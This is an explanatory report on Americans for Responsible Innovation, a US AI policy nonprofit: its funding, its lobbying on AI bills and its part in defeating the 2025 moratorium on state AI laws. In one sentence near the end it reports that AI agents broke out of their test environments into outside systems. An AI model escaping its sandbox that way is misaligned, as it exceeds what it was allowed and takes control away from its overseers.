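# Americans for Responsible Innovation's record in US AI policy fights

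## What is Americans for Responsible Innovation, who pays for it, and what does it want?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that lobbies the US federal government for rules on artificial intelligence. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, who used to run the digital health start-up DynamiCare Health, founded it in late 2023. The group describes itself as bipartisan. Since its public launch in March 2024, it has campaigned for federal AI bills and against attempts by Congress and the White House to override state AI laws.

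Those two kinds of work are connected because companies that dislike state AI laws can ask Congress to override them. Congress has passed little AI legislation, so much of the US law aimed specifically at AI comes from state legislatures. ARI has spent much of its short history fighting over whether Congress should override those laws and what Congress should ask for in return.

### Founders, staff and lobbying

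Carson served two terms in the House and lost a race for the Senate in 2004. Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* reports that he then ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses, worked in weapons intelligence for the Navy in Iraq, took a post at the Pentagon and became president of the University of Tulsa. At the Pentagon he was Under Secretary of the Army and then acting Under Secretary of Defense for personnel and readiness. He co-founded ARI while still at Tulsa and left the university in May 2025 to lead the group full time.

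Until then ARI was small. Its 2024 tax return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces, lists eight employees, with Carson working ten hours a week unpaid and Gastfriend working full time. Revenue rose from about $0.5 million in 2023 to $5.24 million in 2024, when the group spent $2.59 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* page now lists 36 people. Several came from congressional offices. Doug Calidas, who runs government affairs, was chief of staff to the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, and Mitch Kominsky was technology counsel to the Republican senator John Barrasso. The group's coalitions director and its head of communications both came from Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group.

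Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a modest lobbying budget by Washington standards. It reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses for July to September 2024 in a Senate disclosure (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024), and paid two outside lobbying firms $467,500 over the whole year. A later profile by Legis1, a site that follows lobbying, puts ARI's spending at $2.81 million but gives no clear period, which makes a growth rate hard to calculate. For comparison, Bloomberg Government found that registered lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, not counting what Meta, Microsoft and Google spent on in-house lobbyists.

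### Donors and the two legal forms

ARI is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, and its charitable affiliate, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is a 501(c)(3). Donors to the Center can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the Center may lobby only as a limited part of its work and must stay out of election campaigns. ARI may lobby as much as it likes in pursuit of its mission, and may support or oppose candidates as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Its donors get no deduction, and it does not have to name them publicly.

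Many advocacy groups have both a charity and a lobbying organization, mostly because private foundations find it much easier to fund a charity's research and public education than to fund lobbying. The donor lists in *Advocacy with an Impact*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), fit this pattern. The charity's supporters include the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the Laidir Foundation and Founders Pledge. ARI's include Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and several individuals, among them Carson, Gastfriend and the software entrepreneur Steve Newman. One large funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), appears on both lists. Its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

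ARI chose to publish these names, which the law does not require. It did not publish amounts, so it is hard to judge how much it depends on any one donor. At the end of 2024 it had $3.13 million in net assets, and donors had placed restrictions on all but about $30,000 of that. An automatically generated profile on Impala, a database for grant-seekers, gives an unconfirmed figure of $16.8 million in support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. That is nearly three times everything ARI took in through 2024, so if the figure is right, it must include later commitments.

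Critics have long complained that groups with this kind of funding speak for a few wealthy people who fear an AI catastrophe rather than for the public. The complaint spread widely in October 2023, before ARI's launch, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices. Researchers who study present-day problems such as biased algorithms objected that talk of future catastrophe was crowding out their concerns. They were criticizing the foundation and its network, but ARI now takes money from the same source.

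ARI answers in general terms in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, saying that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities and that donors have no part in running it. The rule on corporate money is clear, but it addresses the worry that industry might buy the group's positions, not dependence on a foundation. Outsiders cannot easily test the claim of independence from donors. The range of ARI's donors and work is better evidence in its favor. One donor, Omidyar Network, is known more for its interest in the power of technology companies than for fear of catastrophe, and one of ARI's main campaigns was for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against non-consensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones.

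### Public First Action

In 2025 Carson also co-founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It is a separate 501(c)(4) that focuses on elections, which ARI mostly avoids. ARI reported no campaign activity on its 2024 tax return, and its committee, ARI PAC (2026), had about $19,500 at the start of 2026. Public First Action has allied super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which is for Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which is for Republicans. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile from a project that tracks technology money in politics, lists a third committee, also called Public First.

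This network does take money from an AI company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). A spokesman for the network said Anthropic restricted the company's gift to educating the public about AI policy, but a restricted gift can still free up other funds for campaigns. Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder. That is hard to reconcile with Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), which reported at the end of June that Anthropic had added nothing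 to its original $20 million. The names of most other donors are not public. No Anthropic money appears on ARI's donor lists. However, ARI's president helps to lead a second, legally separate organisation that accepts the kind of money ARI turns down, from a company with a large stake in the laws ARI lobbies on.

Public First lost its biggest fight of 2026, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network spent about $15 million backing Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Leading the Future, a rival network that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the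 defeat hurt Public First's policy goals less than its finances. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, as did the candidate on whom Leading the Future spent the most in a competitive general election. Neither side's win rate means much, because a group can raise its rate by backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC reached a rate of about 92% by winning all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Even Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, call it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

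### What ARI wants

The group's launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), divided its work into three areas. Current harms covered algorithmic bias and election interference. National security covered American competitiveness and export controls, which in practice means limits on selling advanced chips to China. Emerging risks covered threats that "have only begun to appear" and could develop unpredictably as AI improves. Carson now describes the most extreme of these emerging risks more bluntly, as misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and loss of human control over them.

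These concerns usually belong to different camps. People who work on bias or child safety often regard talk of runaway AI as a distraction, and people who worry about runaway AI can see the other problems as minor. Carson argues that the problems are linked through institutions. He told Roll Call that algorithmic discrimination, dangers to children, "AI psychosis" and students letting chatbots do their work all erode democracy and people's ability to think clearly about the future. In his view, a country with weakened institutions will be worse at dealing with misaligned AI when it arrives.

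This causal claim is plausible but loose. It gives a reason to care about both sets of problems, but doesn't help decide which to put first when a congressional office has time for only one bill. It also only partly answers the donor criticism, because a sceptic could say that present harms matter in this argument mainly as steps towards the catastrophe. The political case for working on both is stronger. In *Brad Carson* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, Carson says that AI, unlike electricity or the car, has been unpopular from the start, and that distrust of it crosses party lines. A group that works on children's safety, chips and loss of control has something to discuss with almost any member of Congress.

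Carson wants the law to cover how developers design their models as well as how customers use them. ARI is not asking for AI development to stop, and its ten stated principles include competing goals, such as maintaining America's lead in AI, "embracing transformation", and avoiding regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators.

### Preemption, and the condition ARI attaches to it

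Preemption means that a federal measure overrides state laws or bars states from making or enforcing them. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law takes priority over a conflicting state law, and Congress can decide how much to leave to the states.

Suppose one state requires AI companies to report serious accidents within three days, and Congress then passes a national rule allowing fifteen. If Congress writes its rule as a floor, every company must report within fifteen days, and the state may keep its stricter deadline. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states set a higher one. If Congress writes the rule as a ceiling, no state can set a shorter deadline, and the three-day rule no longer applies. Companies tend to prefer a ceiling because it gives them one standard to meet across the country. Congress could also cancel the state's deadline without setting a federal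 one, which would leave companies with no duty to report.

ARI objects most strongly to that last arrangement. In 2025 the House proposed something close to it, a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. ARI responded that June with a white paper by one of its analysts, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025). Haykel concedes that preemption is "not necessarily harmful" and could prevent a patchwork of conflicting rules. Small companies would avoid high compliance costs, he writes, businesses and consumers would know which rules applied, and American firms would find it easier to compete abroad.

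Haykel objects that the moratorium would have achieved these benefits by removing state protections without replacing them, leaving what he calls "a regulatory vacuum". He reviewed a sample of existing state laws and concluded that the moratorium's wording was broad enough to threaten some laws on social media and data privacy as well as those on AI.

So ARI can accept preemption if Congress first supplies rules of its own. The white paper is vague about how good those rules must be. Haykel asks for a national framework "with similar public interest upshots" to the state laws, which could mean a demanding statute or a fairly thin one, and he does not say whether states should remain free to go further. That vagueness is useful to a lobbying group because it lets ARI bargain over a federal bill that contains preemption, whereas a group opposed to all preemption could only reject it. It also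 means that one cannot tell from the paper alone which federal bills ARI ought to accept.

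## Which federal AI bills did it back, and what became of them?

ARI's clearest legislative success is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Most of the other bills it backed passed in committee or in one chamber, often with little or no opposition, and then stalled. The table lists the main bills, except those on preemption.

| Bill | What it does or would do | What ARI did | Outcome as of December 2026 |
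|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act and AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Write the US AI Safety Institute into law | Co-led letters from companies and nonprofits in 2024 | Committees approved both, but neither passed |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Bans posting intimate images without consent and makes platforms remove them | Co-organized letters, gathered legal scholars, arranged voter calls | Law since May 2025 |
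| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Co-organized a letter in December 2024 | Passed the Senate in 2024 and lapsed in the House; a new version passed the Senate in January 2026 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay and protect people who report chip smuggling | Endorsed it | Passed the Senate in May 2026; no House floor vote |
| MATCH Act | Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment | Endorsed it | Cleared a House committee in April 2026; not law |
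| Hawley–Durbin bill on Section 230 | Deny AI companies immunity for what their models produce | Carson urged the Senate to pass it | Not law |

### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The institute could not force companies to hand over their models, so it relied on voluntary agreements. Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute had begun testing major models before release under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But it had few resources, and because Congress had never authorized it, a new administration could rename, redirect or close it on its own.

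ARI worked on this for most of 2024 through public coalition letters to Congress. In April it joined four other groups in asking Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the four, counted more than 80 signers. In July ARI worked with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, on a letter about the institute itself. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) reports more than 45 signers for that letter.

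The biggest push came on October 21, 2024, when Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), with more than 60 signers, asked the leaders of both chambers to agree on a final AI Safety Institute law before the end of the year. Committees had already approved two bills they could work from, one by Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young and one by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. The signers wanted the law to make the institute permanent and to fund research and pre-release testing of models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called this "the single most important AI policy" that lawmakers could pass that year.

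Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed alongside groups that worry about catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It is unusual for all of them to sign the same request, but this one was easy for the companies to support because it gave them no new duties. Carson himself spoke of "voluntary standards and testing". The companies were asking for a better-funded government partner and an American voice in setting international standards.

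Even so, Congress adjourned without passing either bill, which had consequences for the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents as a "pro-innovation" reform. The new name omitted the word "safety," but FedScoop judged that the body's main role was more or less the same, since it would still evaluate models and act as the industry's main contact in government.

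Larger changes came in autumn 2026. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) describes how the government began to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A month later, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

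ARI's bill would have prevented only part of this, because it would have protected the center's existence better than its independence. A statute could have set the center's duties in law and made it harder to abolish. But the center would still have been inside the Commerce Department, under a secretary who answers to the president, and a legal mandate does little to stop informal reporting.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a new bill by Obernolte that would put the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He is also co-writing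 a broader draft that would combine the same provision, ARI's oldest request, with preemption of many state AI laws. ARI has spent much of its time fighting such preemption.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to take such an image down within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement, which took effect in May 2026, a year after the criminal ban.

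Americans for Responsible Innovation describes itself as "at the center of this fight". It says it helped bring together more than two dozen groups, gathered thousands of voter signatures and coordinated hundreds of calls to House offices. It also organized legal scholars to defend the bill's constitutionality in a memo, a press conference and an op-ed.

Other accounts support part of this, describing ARI as an organizer alongside other groups. Axios' *Tech groups back bills to fight harmful AI imagery* (2024) credits ARI and Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, with organizing a December 2024 letter from 27 groups. The letter backed both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. (ARI's own count varied: MacKenzie's *Coalition Pushes Congress to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* gives "more than 30 groups" under the headline and "over two-dozen" in the first sentence.)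 The Hill's *Advocacy groups urge House panel to pass anti-deepfake porn bill* names ARI as one of four organizers of a second letter, in March 2025, with Encode, the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network and the Sexual Violence Prevention Association.

"At the center" is harder to defend, because the Take It Down Act had powerful supporters before ARI's letters and larger ones after them. Its sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz has credited the bill to the experience of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her. By August 2024 the sponsors' coalition already included the US Chamber of Commerce, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz’s TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The largest letter came from the National Center for Missing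 & Exploited Children in April 2025. More than 185 organizations signed it, according to the committee's *ICYMI*, and ARI was one of them.

The votes also make it unlikely that any one group was decisive. The Senate passed the bill without objection in December 2024 and again in February 2025, after the House had let the first version lapse. Melania Trump then campaigned for it, the president endorsed it, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, promised a floor vote. The House passed it 409 to 2, a margin too large for hundreds of phone calls to have made the difference. The calls may have helped earlier, when House leaders might have let the bill lapse again, but the president's support is a simpler explanation for why they didn't. ARI also had an unusually good connection to one sponsor, Klobuchar, because its head of government affairs used to run her office. That would have given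 ARI access, but it doesn't show that ARI had influence.

The legal work may have mattered more than the calls, because the serious opposition was about free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two digital-rights groups, objected to the takedown duty but did not defend the images. A platform has 48 hours to decide whether a complaint is genuine. It risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful image up, but is protected from lawsuits if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The safe choice is therefore to delete whatever anyone complains about, probably with automated filters. The Act has no specific penalty for false complaints, so people could use it to remove journalism, satire or legal pornography. Critics also feared that an FTC under political pressure would enforce the law selectively. They could point to the president's statement to Congress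 that he planned to use the bill himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

ARI's coalition answered that the protections were "narrowly scoped to respect the First Amendment", according to The Hill. This describes the criminal ban well. Prosecutors must show that the image was not a matter of public concern and, if the victim is an adult, that publishing it caused harm or was intended to. The takedown duty has no such limits. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of this abuse, welcomed the criminal ban but opposed the takedown section, so objections did not come only from free-speech lawyers.

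On balance, the critics seem right about the drafting. Congress could have added a penalty for false complaints, as it did in copyright law, without weakening the protection for victims. It is less clear whether platforms now delete much lawful speech, because the duty has applied for less than seven months.

ARI also calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act the most significant federal AI safety law in the country. That claim relies on a broad definition of "AI safety", since the Act covers real photographs as well as fakes and places no duties on companies that build AI models unless they also run a platform that hosts users' content. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The version that became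 law in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing its major AI systems, with testing procedures and security requirements, and sets up a committee of senior officials to plan for artificial general intelligence. These provisions are less visible than the TAKE IT DOWN Act but closer to what most people in the field mean by AI safety.

### Chips for China

The most advanced AI models need large numbers of specialized chips. ARI wants tighter and better-enforced export controls on these chips, and has endorsed at least two bills for that purpose.

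The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act aims to help the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, detect smuggling networks that run through many countries. The bill would let the bureau pay people who report violations, keep their identities confidential and protect them from retaliation by employers. The Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a similar program for financial fraud. The approach suits smuggling because the people who know where a shipment of chips went are usually employees of the companies that handled it. The protections would not cover staff at AI companies who report that a model is dangerous.

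The MATCH Act would restrict access to the specialized machines that make advanced chips, so that China could not easily build a chip industry to rival America's, Rocco writes for ARI in *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved both bills in April 2026. In the same statement, ARI supported a White House request for $215 million more for the export bureau. Rocco writes that public opinion "strongly supports this approach", but the two poll results offered as evidence are about the use of lethal force and government surveillance, not chip exports.

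On May 20, 2026, the Senate passed the smuggling bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that has no recorded vote and that any senator can block. ARI made a smaller claim this time. In *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, Rocco calls the bill "ARI-endorsed" but does not say that the group caused the result. Sen. Mike Rounds' office, in *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, presents the bill as the work of Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who introduced it in April 2025.

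The House has been slower. One of its committees had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1, according to the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page on wtfvote.us, a vote-tracking site. The site's entry for the Senate bill lists it as "held at the desk", which means the House has received it but has not sent it to a committee. House leaders could schedule a vote at any time, but there is no sign that they have. With so little open opposition, the most likely obstacle is that the bill is a low priority or that someone with influence over the schedule has quietly objected.

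Even if the House acts, the bill would address only part of ARI's complaint. Carson objected in April that China was acquiring American technology "through both legal and illicit means". Whistleblowers can help with the illicit means, but only tighter limits on sales would address the technology China buys with US government approval. Kraus describes the Trump administration's efforts to approve sales of high-performance AI chips to China as a notable exception to its policy of separating the two countries' technology. Congress may be moving toward ARI's position. In November 2026, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported growing hostility to the chipmaker Nvidia in both parties, with many Republicans signaling support for stricter controls.

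Supporters could also attach a chip measure to the defense bill, which has included a lot of other AI policy. But the House passed the 2027 version in July 2026 on a mainly party-line vote, and the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

### Section 230 and who pays for harm

Section 230, passed in 1996, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. An AI company might argue that the law also covers its chatbot's answers because they are somebody else's content, or it might ask Congress for similar protection. Carson opposed both ideas before the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026.

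Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, bases his argument on the wording of the law, which protects a platform from liability for information that "another" party provides. A chatbot's user supplies only a prompt, while the company chooses the training data, tunes the model and runs it, so the company is largely responsible for the answer. On this reading, the law does not protect the company from liability for that answer. It could still protect a social network where a user posts an AI-generated picture, because the network only hosts the picture.

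Carson nevertheless wants Congress to say this explicitly, and urged it to pass a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin that would do so. The reason is the 1997 case *Zeran v. America Online*. Before Section 230, a distributor such as a bookshop could be liable if it kept supplying material it knew was harmful. The court in *Zeran* held that Section 230 protected platforms even after they had been notified of harmful material. Later courts extended the protection to recommendation algorithms and product design. Carson argues that judges who face a new technology without guidance may stretch a law well beyond its text, and that Congress then finds the result very hard to undo.

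Carson's testimony also compares preemption with Section 230. He calls both "meta-laws", which decide who may govern an industry before anyone has decided how. If Congress blocks state laws and lawsuits without providing a federal alternative, he argues, courts never hear the cases they would use to develop rules, and the industry grows strong enough to defend its exemption. Carson is more specific than ARI's 2025 white paper about what Congress should provide in exchange for preemption. He proposes liability standards that agencies set by category of risk and can revise, independent audits, and compulsory insurance priced according to what a system can do.

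The argument about chatbot answers is strong. The comparison with preemption is weaker, because preemption is not always immunity. Congress could bar states from passing laws specifically about AI and still let injured people sue under the ordinary law of negligence or defective products. That would leave gaps, but it would not give AI companies the immunity that Section 230 gave platforms. Carson says the preemption proposals so far amount to immunity, and whether that is fair depends on the text of each one, starting with the 2025 moratorium. Carson's own plan includes a conditional and much narrower form of immunity, with "safe harbors" that legally protect companies that pass an outside review. The disagreement is therefore over what a company should have to do to earn protection.

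Carson also says little about what Section 230 achieved. The law's defenders say its broad shield made it possible to run a site full of strangers' posts at all. A letter to the Senate that ARI led with the Institute for Family Studies, on behalf of 28 organizations, gives the law more credit. ARI quotes the letter as saying that the law "played an important role in the early internet", but the signers complain that it also let platforms escape responsibility for foreseeable harm.

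Congress has not passed the Hawley–Durbin bill. In October 2026 a House Democrat was still circulating a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The end of the current Congress

Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Other AI bills have also been delayed. In September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do about AI.

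The bills may fare better next year. Democrats take over the majority in January, and even the trade group Chamber of Progress has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus in November after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into outside systems. George Whitesides, one of its chairs, told Politico that most existing House groups focus on educating members or writing bills within one party. He wants the caucus to refine bills and get them to the House floor (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has been waiting on the House floor since May.

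## How was the 2025 moratorium defeated, and how much of that was ARI's doing?

In the summer of 2025 ARI helped defeat the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, but opponents did not have the four Republican votes they needed until a few hours before the end. ARI was one of several groups that organized the opposition, and independent accounts do not support its later claim to have led that effort.

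### The House text and the argument for it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. A year later, House Republicans put a version of it in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the package of tax and spending cuts that President Trump wanted to sign by July 4.

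The House text would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. An automated decision system could be any software that uses statistics or data analysis to produce a score or recommendation that materially influences a person's decision. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws that apply to all technologies alike, and criminal penalties. The House passed the bill in May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

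Supporters argued that AI products cross state lines and that companies cannot sensibly follow a different rulebook in each state. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. Supporters also warned that China would benefit from a patchwork of state laws. Some lawmakers hoped that a pause would push Congress to act. Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who co-wrote one of the AI Safety Institute bills, called it a "hand-forcing mechanism", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

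Supporters of the moratorium had trouble showing that state laws conflict. Obsolete's reporter asked them for examples of AI rules that no company could obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of two incompatible duties. Companies can usually comply by following the strictest rule that applies to them. But working out which definitions apply costs money, and if every company follows the strictest rule, one large state ends up setting policy for the country. Those are good reasons for a federal standard, but the House text would have paused state AI laws for ten years without creating one.

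### The broadband condition

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of these bills, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, decides what qualifies. Inside Global Tech (2025) explains that a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed that test, so Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal money. States would have to suspend their AI laws to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them.

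The parliamentarian accepted this version on June 21, to the surprise of lobbyists on both sides. The next argument was over how much money a state could lose. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the bill would add $500 million. Cruz said only the new money was at stake. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded that courts would most likely read the text as covering all the money. Doug Calidas, ARI's head of government affairs, made the same point to Axios (2025). The parliamentarian then reopened her review. On June 27 Senate Democrats announced that the provision could stay only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Democrats still argued that a state that took any new money and broke the moratorium could lose its older grant too, which Cruz's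 office denied.

The condition got the moratorium past the parliamentarian but made it harder to defend politically. Some Republican senators disliked putting popular internet grants at risk, and Axios concluded that the tactic "backfired". The condition would also have left in place the patchwork of state laws that the moratorium's supporters wanted to end. Obsolete calculated that Montana's BEAD money was worth 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York's. Rural, mostly Republican states would therefore have felt the most pressure to suspend their laws, while New York and California, whose laws worried the industry most, could have turned down the new money and kept regulating.

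### A deal that lasted a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the moratorium's loudest critic in her party. She wanted to protect laws on children's online safety and her state's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to copy a musician's voice or likeness without consent. But Axios (2025) obtained a proposal she had privately circulated for a two-year moratorium that exempted existing state laws.

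On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. She accepted partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, which cites Politico.

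A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. At 9:55 that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published an analysis of this wording in *The AI Moratorium*. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court could find the burden disproportionate for that reason, and the law Blackburn most wanted to save would lose its protection. The R Street Institute replied in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the deal only named a few more kinds of general law that would stay in force. Arnold and Bullock had the stronger argument, because even if a court eventually took R Street's view, companies could have sued first, and states would have had to defend their laws one at a time.

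On Monday, opponents pressed Blackburn from two directions. More than 130 groups, including ARI, sent senators a letter about the loophole. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the White House, went on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and told listeners to call their senators. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, follows the day almost hour by hour. Bannon phoned Blackburn in the morning and promised his audience's support if she dropped the deal. At about 8 p.m. she announced that the deal's language was "not acceptable", and an hour later she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

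### Why 99–1 overstates the margin

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who caucused with the Democrats. If every senator voted, an amendment to strike the moratorium needed 51 votes, so it had to win at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it.

While the deal held, opponents had 49 votes, including those of two Republicans they could rely on, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also counts Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels, but his vote would still have left them one vote short of the 51 they needed. Other Republicans, including Rick Scott and Kevin Cramer, had expressed concerns without committing themselves. By Nguyen's count, Blackburn's change of mind brought the total to 50, and Susan Collins of Maine then made it 51.

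After that, Republicans had little reason to keep defending the provision. Supporters had hoped that Trump would endorse the compromise overnight and give nervous senators political cover, but he made no statement. Cruz gave up and voted to strike his own proposal. Chilson, who had supported the moratorium, said afterwards that Republican leaders had wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party before the final vote on the bill. That explanation fits the timing. Most of the 52 Republican votes against the moratorium came from senators who knew it had already lost, so the tally is little evidence of how those senators would have voted on Sunday night. Cruz insisted that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

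### What ARI did

ARI's campaign began well before the deal. On June 6 it published Haykel's white paper, which assesses how likely the moratorium was to void each of 16 state laws. Haykel rated this likely for six laws, possible for eight and unlikely for two.

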